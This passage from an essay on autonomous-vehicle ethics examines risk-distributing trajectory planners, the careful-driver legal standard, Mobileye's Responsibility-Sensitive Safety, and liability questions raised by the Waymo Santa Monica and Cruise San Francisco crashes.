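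### The European expert group's recommendations

An independent expert group advising the European Commission also moved from dilemmas to risk. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 recommendations: six on road safety, nine on data and algorithms, and five on responsibility. The group's chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, had co-written the best-known dilemma surveys. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021), by the group's rapporteur, places the report in a wider turn away from trolley cases and towards safety, justice and responsibility. Santoni de Sio adds that these are old problems of road traffic. For example, speed limiters could save many lives, but even rich countries have not made them compulsory, mainly out of concern for drivers' freedom.

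Two of the recommendations deal with how a car should distribute risk. Under recommendation 5, cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them as much protection as other road users. Pedestrians and cyclists should not have to adapt to the car. Under recommendation 6, a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash may count as ethical if it "emerges organically from a continuous statistical distribution of risk" that aims at safer roads and at equality between kinds of road user. On this view, crashes need no separate rule, because the planner handles them with the same priorities it uses to pass a bicycle.

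That simplifies the problem of unavoidable collisions, but someone still has to choose the priorities and defend them. "The same level of protection" could mean giving every road user the same clearance or leaving everyone with the same risk. Equal risk is a much more demanding standard, since a cyclist has no steel body around them. The emphasis on distribution is still sound because, as Hölzer points out, a system that minimises the total number of crashes could shift danger from people in cars to people outside them without this showing in the total.

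### A planner that counts everyone's risk

The most detailed attempt to turn these recommendations into software comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp describe their planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year and made the code public. Geisslinger develops it further in a doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The planner runs through four steps ten times a second.

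The planner first estimates the risk that each candidate trajectory poses to every road user nearby. A neural network predicts the most likely path of each of the other road users, with a bell-shaped spread of positions around it. The planner then calculates the probability of a collision from how much of that spread overlaps with the space the car will occupy.

Harm runs from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed, written Δv. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, with masses m₁ and m₂, speeds v₁ and v₂, and an angle α between their directions, the formula is:

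Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 30 km/h runs into the back of a bicycle travelling at 15 km/h, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 14 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h. In a head-on collision between two equally heavy cars, each travelling at 30 km/h, each car's speed changes by 30 km/h.

A second formula converts Δv into harm:

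H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

This formula gives the probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale, as an S-shaped curve that rises with Δv. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants c₀ and c₁ to US crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles, and c₂ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. The formula leaves out age, sex and damage to property. Hits on the driver's side also appeared worse in the crash records, but only because that seat is always occupied, so the researchers treated the two sides as equal.

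The planner calculates the risk to each road user at each moment by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. It then keeps only each road user's highest value along the trajectory, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at two successive moments are not independent, and adding them would count much of the danger twice.

Next, the planner compares each trajectory's risk with a maximum acceptable level. If any feasible trajectory is below this limit, the planner must choose one that is. Otherwise it may choose any feasible trajectory, but it considers only risk and ignores delay and comfort. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car catches up with a slow scooter on a country road with trucks coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind, although the software has no rules about overtaking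 or safe distances. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it may not detect the danger until the car has pulled out.

A limit of one in ten million is less cautious than it sounds, because it applies to each trajectory and not to a person's total exposure. If driverless cars overtook a cyclist 50 times a day, always at the limit, the risks would add up to nearly 0.002 in a year, or about one serious injury for every 550 such cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value. They point out that speed limits already implicitly trade risk against mobility, and they want a public debate about the number.

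The planner then scores the remaining trajectories. In its cost function, the risk cost has four parts:

- *Total risk* is the average of everyone's risks, so it is lowest when the sum is lowest.
- *Equality* is the average difference between the risks of any two road users.
- *Worst harm* is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that trajectory, however unlikely, raised to a power that keeps it on a similar scale to the other costs.
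- *Responsibility* is a discount on the risks of people who are responsible for the danger.

The planner multiplies each of the first three by a weight, adds the results, and subtracts the discount. (The preprint's formula repeats the total-risk cost where the discount belongs, but the text makes the intended formula clear.) In the fourth step, the car drives the trajectory with the lowest score.

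Geisslinger explains why no single one of these principles is enough. Suppose one option gives one person a 50% chance of the worst possible harm, rated 1, and another person no risk, while the alternative gives both a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. Minimising total risk means choosing the first option, 0.5 against 0.6, although one person bears all of the risk. Minimising the worst harm can instead mean accepting a higher total risk. It favours certain harms of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other over a 50% chance that both suffer a harm of 1, although the total expected harm is slightly higher, 1.1 against 1.

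### Three ways past a cyclist

Suppose the planner has three ways to pass a cyclist while a car approaches from the other direction. Option A is close and fast, B leaves more room, and C goes furthest into the oncoming lane. The risks below, in thousandths, are invented and much too high for real traffic, so that the differences are easy to see. The cyclist's risk of 4.0 under A could come from a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.4.

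| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 2.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.13 |

A selfish planner, which minimises only the passenger's risk, picks A. A planner that minimises total risk picks B. Compared with A, B raises the passenger's risk by 0.4 and the oncoming driver's by 0.8, but lowers the cyclist's by 2.5. A planner that optimises only for equality picks C.

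If the planner combines total risk and equality, the choice between B and C depends on their weights. C has a slightly higher average risk than B (1.07 against 1.00) but a much smaller average difference, so the planner chooses C when equality has more than an eighth of the weight of total risk. A modest concern for equality is therefore enough to make the car accept more total risk and put its own passenger at twice the risk.

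### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded and some written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner and with a standard one that had no risk costs. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally. The researchers left out the responsibility cost because the other road users followed fixed scripts and never reacted to the car, so it made little sense to ask who was responsible for a collision.

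Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users, risks to the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Risks to everyone else, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical planner. The standard planner produced the highest risks for all groups.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison using weights from a survey and reports the harm from all simulated crashes. It also tests each principle on its own. In the table, a value of 1 represents the greatest possible harm to one road user.

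| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Of these, vulnerable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish one, but total harm hardly changed because other people were harmed more. Harm to the car's own passengers rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about 1.07, calculated by subtracting the figure for vulnerable road users from the figure for all other road users.

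Minimising total risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the full combination, and slightly better overall. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risks at all, with the other principles adding little. But differences this small could be due to chance, since a single severe crash can raise any of these numbers by as much as 1.

The scenarios are also much harder than normal traffic. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved only 36% of them in one round and 50% in the other. Scripted traffic can also produce odd results. When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk to the ethical planner, total harm fell to 12.00 at a limit of one in 100,000 but rose again to 12.73 at the stricter limit of one in a million. A stricter limit should make a car slower and safer in real traffic, but in the simulation a car that slows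 down may get hit by a vehicle that can't brake for it. The test is decent evidence that a planner can shift risk on purpose, but weak evidence of how much injury this would prevent on a real street.

### Risk as the other road users see it

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. Suppose a driverless car comes up through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car may estimate a low risk because it uses its own planned path in the calculation. The other driver doesn't know that plan and may brake or swerve in surprise.

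They built a planner that estimates two risks for each encounter, one based on the car's uncertainty about the other road user and one based on that road user's presumed uncertainty about the car. An egoistic version minimises only the first risk, an altruistic version only the second, and a collective version the average of both. They ran all three versions in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 from recordings of a US highway.

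Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered other road users' risk by 8.4 to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain they were about the car. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective car waited. The collective car lost little time at the junctions, covering about 1% less distance on average. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it put the car in considerable danger without making the others much safer.

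These percentages are reductions in estimated risk, not in crashes. The other road users again followed scripts, and Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set those users' uncertainty by hand, because there are hardly any models yet of how people predict what a driverless car will do. Their point about uncertainty holds, but they are wrong to say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. Its harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values for the same collision.

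Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as the Munich team, and they mention in passing that it often gave physically impossible predictions that were far too confident, especially for the first moments. They switched to a simpler model whenever a prediction required an impossible acceleration. The network's unreliability is the most damaging point they raise about the Munich planner, because a planner with wrong collision probabilities can share out the real risks badly even if it shares out the estimated ones perfectly.

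### Principles taken out of context

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they objected that the planner applies some of its ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

The complaint about context applies especially to the worst-harm cost. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and the life prospects of its least advantaged group, not about single decisions. He also set probabilities aside because the people in his thought experiment choose principles without knowing how likely they are to end up in any position.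 A planner does have estimates of the probabilities, but the worst-harm cost doesn't use them. In the simulations, a planner that followed only this principle did nearly as much harm as one that ignored risk, and it also did badly for vulnerable road users.

The conflict between the principles is less of a problem. Geisslinger argues that each principle goes wrong on its own and that a weighted sum lets them correct one another. The European expert group had also asked for several principles. Conflict is normal in ethics, and a planner needs some way to resolve it, but a weighted sum can hide how the conflict is resolved. Geisslinger set the exponent in the worst-harm cost by experiment, to bring that cost to roughly the size of the others. Changing the exponent changes how much worst harm matters, even if the published weight stays the same.

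### Levelling down

Philosophers have long objected to equality as a goal in itself because one can achieve it by making some people worse off and nobody better off. They call this levelling down. Geisslinger gives an extreme case, in which one option is certain to do the worst possible harm to two people and the other gives one of them a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1. Under the equality principle, the first option is better because both people are equally badly off.

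The planner also counts total risk, which rules out the extreme case but not milder ones. Trajectory B from the example has risks of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. Suppose a trajectory D is identical except that the passenger's risk is 1.0. D is worse for the passenger and better for no one. Its average risk is 0.17 higher than B's, but its average difference is 0.33 lower. If total risk and equality have equal weights, as in the published test, D gets the better score.

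This does not depend on the chosen numbers, because slightly raising the lowest risk in a group always reduces the average difference by twice as much as it raises the average risk, however many people there are. A planner that minimises both therefore rewards levelling down whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk. The survey weights in Geisslinger's dissertation are well below that threshold. The effect is clear in the simulations that used equality alone. Compared with minimising total risk, this increased harm to the car from 9.32 to 14.74 and reduced harm to everyone else only from 5.58 to 5.50.

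A fairly simple remedy is to give more weight to higher risks instead of penalising differences. For example, a planner could minimise the sum of the squared risks, which is 16.05 for A, 3.50 for B, 3.44 for C and 4.25 for D. The planner would still choose C, which protects the cyclist, but it would never choose D over B, because raising anyone's risk always raises the sum. Philosophers call the idea behind this prioritarianism. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that one person's loss is not in itself a gain for anyone else.

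### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues do not prescribe the weights. They would like a social consensus to set them, and suggest that countries, cultures or even individual users might choose different ones.

Geisslinger's dissertation uses an online survey to estimate these weights. In each of nine questions, participants chose between two ways of distributing risk between two unnamed people, without knowing which person they might be. Each person faced some probability of some harm. From the answers of 247 people, Geisslinger calculated average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality. For about 81% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with 7% for random answers, so the three principles describe people's choices reasonably well.

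This is a better method than asking whom a car should kill, because it includes probabilities. But most participants were German men in their twenties, their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus. People who prefer to keep the worst possible harm low in an abstract choice between two options also have not agreed to a planner that factors in very unlikely collisions many times a minute.

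Letting each passenger choose the weights would be worse. The dilemma surveys suggest that many would choose to protect themselves, and cyclists would have no say. EU rules from 2022 already forbid a fully automated car to put the lives of people inside above those of people outside. The company is not much better placed to decide, because it profits from the rides and answers to its customers. That leaves a public authority, which can hear from people who walk and cycle as well as from those who ride. It would not have to set the weights precisely, because the simulations suggest that counting outsiders' risks fully matters far more than exactly how a planner combines the three principles. Whether an authority should fix weights at all, or set firm limits that no weighting can override, is a separate question about how to write norms into software.

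### Whether carelessness should count

The responsibility cost is the most controversial part of the planner. It assigns each road user a value r between 0 and just under 1 and removes that share of their risk from the total-risk cost. A person can get a positive value for breaking a traffic rule, for following another vehicle, or simply for being in a heavy motor vehicle that brings more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues do not say how large the values should be.

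Suppose the cyclist in the example has no lights and the planner sets r at 0.6, so it counts only 40% of the cyclist's risk. The totals are then 1.9 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.6 for C. A planner that minimises total risk switches from B to A, and the cyclist's actual risk rises from 1.5 to 4.0. The equality cost would count against this switch, but the discount can still expose someone to much more risk for forgetting to charge a lamp.

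The preprint's formula averages the risks over all road users but subtracts the discount in full. With three road users, any r above a third would make the total-risk cost fall as the responsible person's risk rises, which its designers did not intend. The dissertation corrects this by also dividing the discount by the number of road users, so a careless person's safety can count for less but never negatively.

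Geisslinger and colleagues defend the discount on two grounds. It seems fair that those who create a danger should bear more of it, and the discount might deter people from stepping in front of driverless cars just because they know the cars will stop. The second argument is weak because pedestrians would have to know about a term in a cost function to be deterred by it, and anyone willing to step in front of a moving car has already accepted a far more obvious danger.

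The argument from fairness is better, but it is hard for a car to apply. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. Geisslinger adds that a vehicle may seem to be at fault when it is only avoiding another vehicle that the car's sensors can't detect. Nobody would hold a five-year-old responsible for chasing a ball into the road, yet the planner is designed to ignore age, so it would discount the child's safety just as it would an adult's. The discount is also hard to reconcile with the expert group's recommendation that cars should adapt to vulnerable road users.

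If a pedestrian runs into the road and the car could swerve towards a cyclist who has done nothing wrong, it still matters that the cyclist had no part in creating the danger. The German Ethics Commission took a similar view when it ruled out sacrificing people who are not involved. A planner can account for this by limiting how much risk it shifts onto the cyclist, while still counting the pedestrian's risk in full. When nobody else is at risk and braking would only delay the passenger by a few seconds, the pedestrian's carelessness is no reason to brake later.

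## The careful driver as a standard, and who must meet it

Someone must set a maximum acceptable risk for the Munich planner, because its designers did not. The law has never set such a number for human drivers either. Its standard is how a competent and careful driver would have behaved in the same situation, and several governments now want to apply that standard to driverless cars. On this view, a driverless car must take as much care to protect other people as such a driver would.

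The careful-driver standard differs from both obeying the law and minimising harm. Consider a car approaching an ice-cream van parked on a British street where the limit is 30 mph (48 km/h). The limit allows the car to pass at 30, but a careful driver slows to perhaps 10 or 15 because a child may run out from behind the van. A car that minimises harm would weigh the small chance of hitting a child against the chance of being hit from behind, and the answer might be 8 mph or 20. It may also have to work out which of two strangers to hit, which nobody expects of a careful driver. A driver can meet the standard and still injure a child who runs out too late for anyone to stop.

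The comparison with a human is ambiguous because a car has different abilities. It could mean that the car only has to do as well as a careful human would, or that it has to take as much care as a careful human would with the car's abilities. Suppose the car's lidar picks up a child's feet under the van. A human driver would probably have missed them, and could be careful without slowing further, but a careful person who had noticed them would slow down more. The second, more demanding reading also requires extra care where the car is worse than a person. If the car can't tell whether a parent is holding a child's hand, it should pass more slowly than a driver who can. This reading seems right to the extent that care means acting on what you know, but regulators have mostly adopted the first, which is easier to test.

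### The standard in British and UN law

British law already holds people to this standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the phrase to self-driving cars. Its second section, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without such cars.

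The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until September 9, and Parliament is due to receive the final statement in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Some of the principles are unsurprising, such as following traffic law and adapting to the weather. The third requires cars to predict hazards as well as respond to them. The sixth requires them to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which is a weaker form of the European expert group's demand for equal protection.

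The act would allow a higher standard than the careful human, but the draft does not set one. The Department for Transport gives three main reasons: nobody has defined a higher standard, extra requirements would delay cars that should save lives, and a draft UN regulation on automated driving uses the same standard. The first reason is weak, because the department also found no clear definition of careful and competent driving. When it asked people what the phrase meant, they mostly listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

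This is at least a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department expects roads to be safer if every car meets it. That is likely, provided the cars don't also make mistakes that people never make.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, describes the careful driver in numbers. One of the reference models in its guidance describes a driver who faces another car cutting in, and the automated car should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. The driver perceives a risk once the other car is 37.5 centimetres off the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to assess it, and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. Full braking, at about 7.6 metres per second squared, takes another 0.6 seconds to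 build up.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that the UN models cover ethically straightforward situations. Another car cuts in, moves out of the lane, revealing an obstacle, or brakes ahead, and everybody benefits if the automated car avoids the crash. The models describe how quickly a careful driver reacts once there is a danger, but not how fast to drive past an ice-cream van when no child is in sight.

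### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, wanted a duty of care precise enough to check mathematically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car on a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it. RSS therefore requires that a car never cause a crash, and that it make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

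To do this, a driver has to assume something about what other people might do, because no one could drive while allowing for everything. RSS makes these assumptions explicit and builds five common-sense rules on them. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way, and must be careful where visibility is poor and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

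The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. The following car has to allow for a bad case, in which the car ahead brakes hard while the following car is still speeding up, and the following car then brakes only gently. The distance depends on these quantities, shown with values for a worked case:

- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the following and leading cars: both 20 m/s (72 km/h)
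- ρ, the following car's response time: 0.5 s
- a, the most it accelerates before it responds: 3 m/s²
- b, the least it brakes afterwards: 4 m/s²
- B, the hardest the leading car brakes: 8 m/s²

During the response time, the following car travels v₁ρ + ½aρ², which is 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 metres, and its speed rises to v₁ + aρ = 21.5 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant rate stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice that rate. The following car therefore needs another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres, or 68.2 in total. The leading car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The gap at the start has to cover the difference:

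d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

This gives 43.2 metres, a gap of 2.2 seconds at 20 m/s, which is close to the two-second rule that driving instructors teach. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the leading car brakes harder. After the two cars' speeds match, the leading car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

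Under RSS, a situation is dangerous if the gap falls below the minimum, and the following car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents a collision. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes too short, it was just long enough a moment earlier, so the proper response restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous moment in the trip.

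*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this result in KeYmaera X, a program for proving things about systems that combine software and physical motion. The paper also describes a way to turn the model into Python code so that the safety proof also applies to the code. The proof is useful because it covers every combination of speeds rather than a sample, but it concerns a car that has the other car's exact position and speed, which a real car has to estimate.

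### Who picks the numbers, and whether avoiding blame is enough

Someone must choose the response time and the acceleration and braking rates used in the formula, and small changes to them affect the result a lot. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the worked case. The last column assumes cars five metres long that all keep exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
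| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Following car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 24 m | 2,500 |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m | 1,050 |
| Leading car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| Leading car may stop instantly | 68 m | 1,000 |

A company that promises slightly harder braking can nearly halve the gap and fit a thousand more cars into each lane every hour. The proof is valid for every row. It shows that a car that keeps the gap will not hit the car ahead if the assumptions hold, but it cannot show which assumptions are reasonable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and says the difference depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values. They are right, for the same reasons that a company should not choose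 the risk weights in its own planner.

The numbers also determine who is to blame. Suppose the gap is already too short and the leading driver brakes at 10 m/s² because a child has run into the road. Under RSS, a leading car in this situation must not brake harder than B, which is 8 m/s² in the worked case. If the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the leading car, the driver who braked for the child is the one who responded improperly under the formula, a conclusion few courts would accept. A higher B avoids this result but lengthens the gap every car must keep.

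The fifth rule of RSS goes beyond blame by requiring a car to prevent crashes that would be someone else's fault. If another car drifts into its lane, the car has to brake or move aside, provided this doesn't break its duties to anyone else. But the formal version of the rule applies only once the situation is already dangerous, and it defines an evasive manoeuvre as one that avoids the collision altogether. If the car can't avoid the collision but could make it much milder by braking, the rule doesn't require it to brake, although a careful driver would.

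A careful driver also acts long before there is any danger, such as by dropping back from a car that is weaving. RSS permits this but does not require it if the gap is already long enough. RSS works best as a minimum standard, combined with a planner that also tries to reduce harm.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child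 near a school* (2026). She had minor injuries, and got up and walked to the side of the road.

Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the model is accurate, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a serious injury.

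But the comparison leaves out how the car got into that situation. *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced Waymo's model of an attentive driver, and the Santa Monica figure almost certainly comes from that model. The benchmark is strict in one respect, because the modelled driver always watches the hazard, which no real person manages. But the model covers only what happens after a conflict begins. Until then, it copies the behaviour of the car it is compared with, including its speed, so the modelled driver was also doing 17 mph past a school. The model therefore cannot show whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly.

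A rough calculation shows how much approach speed matters. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its speeds before and after. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 in the distance it had, and 17² − 6² is 253. Stopping from 15 mph takes only 15², or 225, so if the car had been doing 15 mph and the child had appeared at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. Waymo's modelled human, who reacts more slowly, would have slowed from 17 mph to 14. The difference between those squares is 93, and 9² is 81, so that driver would have stopped in time from 9 mph. The calculation doesn't reconstruct the crash, because a slower car would have been further back when she ran out. But it shows that a driver with slower reactions can do better than the car by approaching more cautiously.

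Would a careful human have slowed down that much? The car was well below the 25 mph limit where the crash happened, but it hit the girl only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, which it had left about two seconds earlier. These details come from the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents. Video showed five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car, went round the front of it and ran across the road from behind the SUV ahead. A driver would expect children to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time, and the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the same school.

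The objection that a careful human would have slowed earlier is therefore strong, though nobody has shown how much slower such a driver would have gone. One could find out by measuring how fast driving examiners, for example, pass that queue on a school morning. RSS covers this situation with its rule about limited visibility, but someone again has to choose what to assume about how fast a hidden child might run out and from where.

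The US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the posted limits, and what it did after the impact. NHTSA also asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply appears to withhold the answers. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account on March 3, and neither agency seems to have announced a conclusion by early December. Both are looking at more than reaction time, and Waymo's comparison does not address NHTSA's question about caution.

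### Who owes the duty when nobody drives

If a human driver passes a school too fast and hits a child, the driver has failed in a duty to the child. With nobody at the wheel, it is less clear who has failed. Some philosophers think there may be nobody. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in a 2004 article on machines that learn, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
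2. The passenger, if there is one, has no control over how the car drives.
3. The engineers could not foresee this particular choice, especially if the planner learned it from examples.
4. The car cannot be morally responsible, because it is not a full ethical agent.
5. So when a driverless car drives badly and hurts someone, there may be nobody who is morally responsible.

The claim about the engineers is the weakest. They couldn't foresee that this particular child would run into the street, but anyone could foresee that some children near schools would. Someone decided how cautious the cars should be there, or failed to consider it. A person can be responsible for a policy without foreseeing each of its results, just as a bus company is responsible for a timetable that its drivers can meet only by speeding.

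This reply doesn't cover faults that come from hundreds of small decisions by people who each did their job reasonably well, or behavior by a learned planner that no test would have revealed. But in such cases it is less obvious that someone must be to blame. We don't look for a culprit when a careful human driver hits a child who ran out too late for the driver to stop. The lack of someone to blame is troubling mainly when the car drove worse than we would accept from a person, and then the maker will usually have had a chance to discover the problem.

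A different reply is to prevent the gap through design. According to Suryana and colleagues, the idea of "meaningful human control" arose from worries about responsibility for autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory in 2018. One of its conditions, called tracking, is that a system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people. A car that slows near a school because parents and residents have good reason to want this would meet the condition, even if nobody steers it. Tracking helps in deciding what the car should do, but we still need to know who is responsible if it fails to slow down.

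The law can settle in advance who is answerable, because it doesn't have to prove personal blame first. The British act makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for ensuring that the car keeps meeting the legal test for driving itself safely and lawfully. The government can fine this entity or withdraw its authorisation. A car that can travel without anyone in charge on board will also need a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. The act protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

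This makes it clear whom to pursue, but it does not fully replace blame. Parents may want someone to admit that the car should have slowed down, and an insurance payment does not give them that.

In the United States, an injured person suing the manufacturer would typically rely on product liability. That often means proving that the design was defective and that a reasonable alternative existed, which takes expensive experts and access to the software. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, propose a simpler approach in which courts would treat the "computer driver" as if it owed the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would pay.

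In the Santa Monica case, a jury would then only have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have passed that queue at 17 mph, which is the kind of question juries already answer about people. It would not need to find a flaw in the planner.

Courts judge negligence mainly by conduct, so they can treat a computer as negligent even though it cannot care about anyone. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one, although she was doing her best. Courts can disregard a computer's lack of feelings just as they disregarded her inexperience. Calling the computer negligent is a legal fiction, but it does no harm as long as everyone remembers that the company pays and has to fix the software.

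A more serious difficulty is that the human standard may become too low. If a driverless car has a crash that a computer could easily have avoided but a careful human could not, Widen and Koopman's rule gives the victim no claim in negligence, though the victim could still bring a product liability claim. *Automation and Ethics* (Kvalnes, 2019) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott to compare the machine with a hypothetical "reasonable computer" instead. This standard would rise as the technology improves. But Abbott also wants to protect manufacturers from strict liability, which makes them pay without any proof of carelessness, because it could slow the spread of safer machines. Courts would also have trouble deciding what a reasonable computer does while only a few companies run driverless cars. For now the human standard is easier to apply, but it should remain a minimum.

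### Cruise's two failures

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, failed in two ways after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) blames the human driver for the crash, which is fair for the first impact.

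The car stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching more than 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was designed to pull over and clear the lane. The woman survived with serious injuries.

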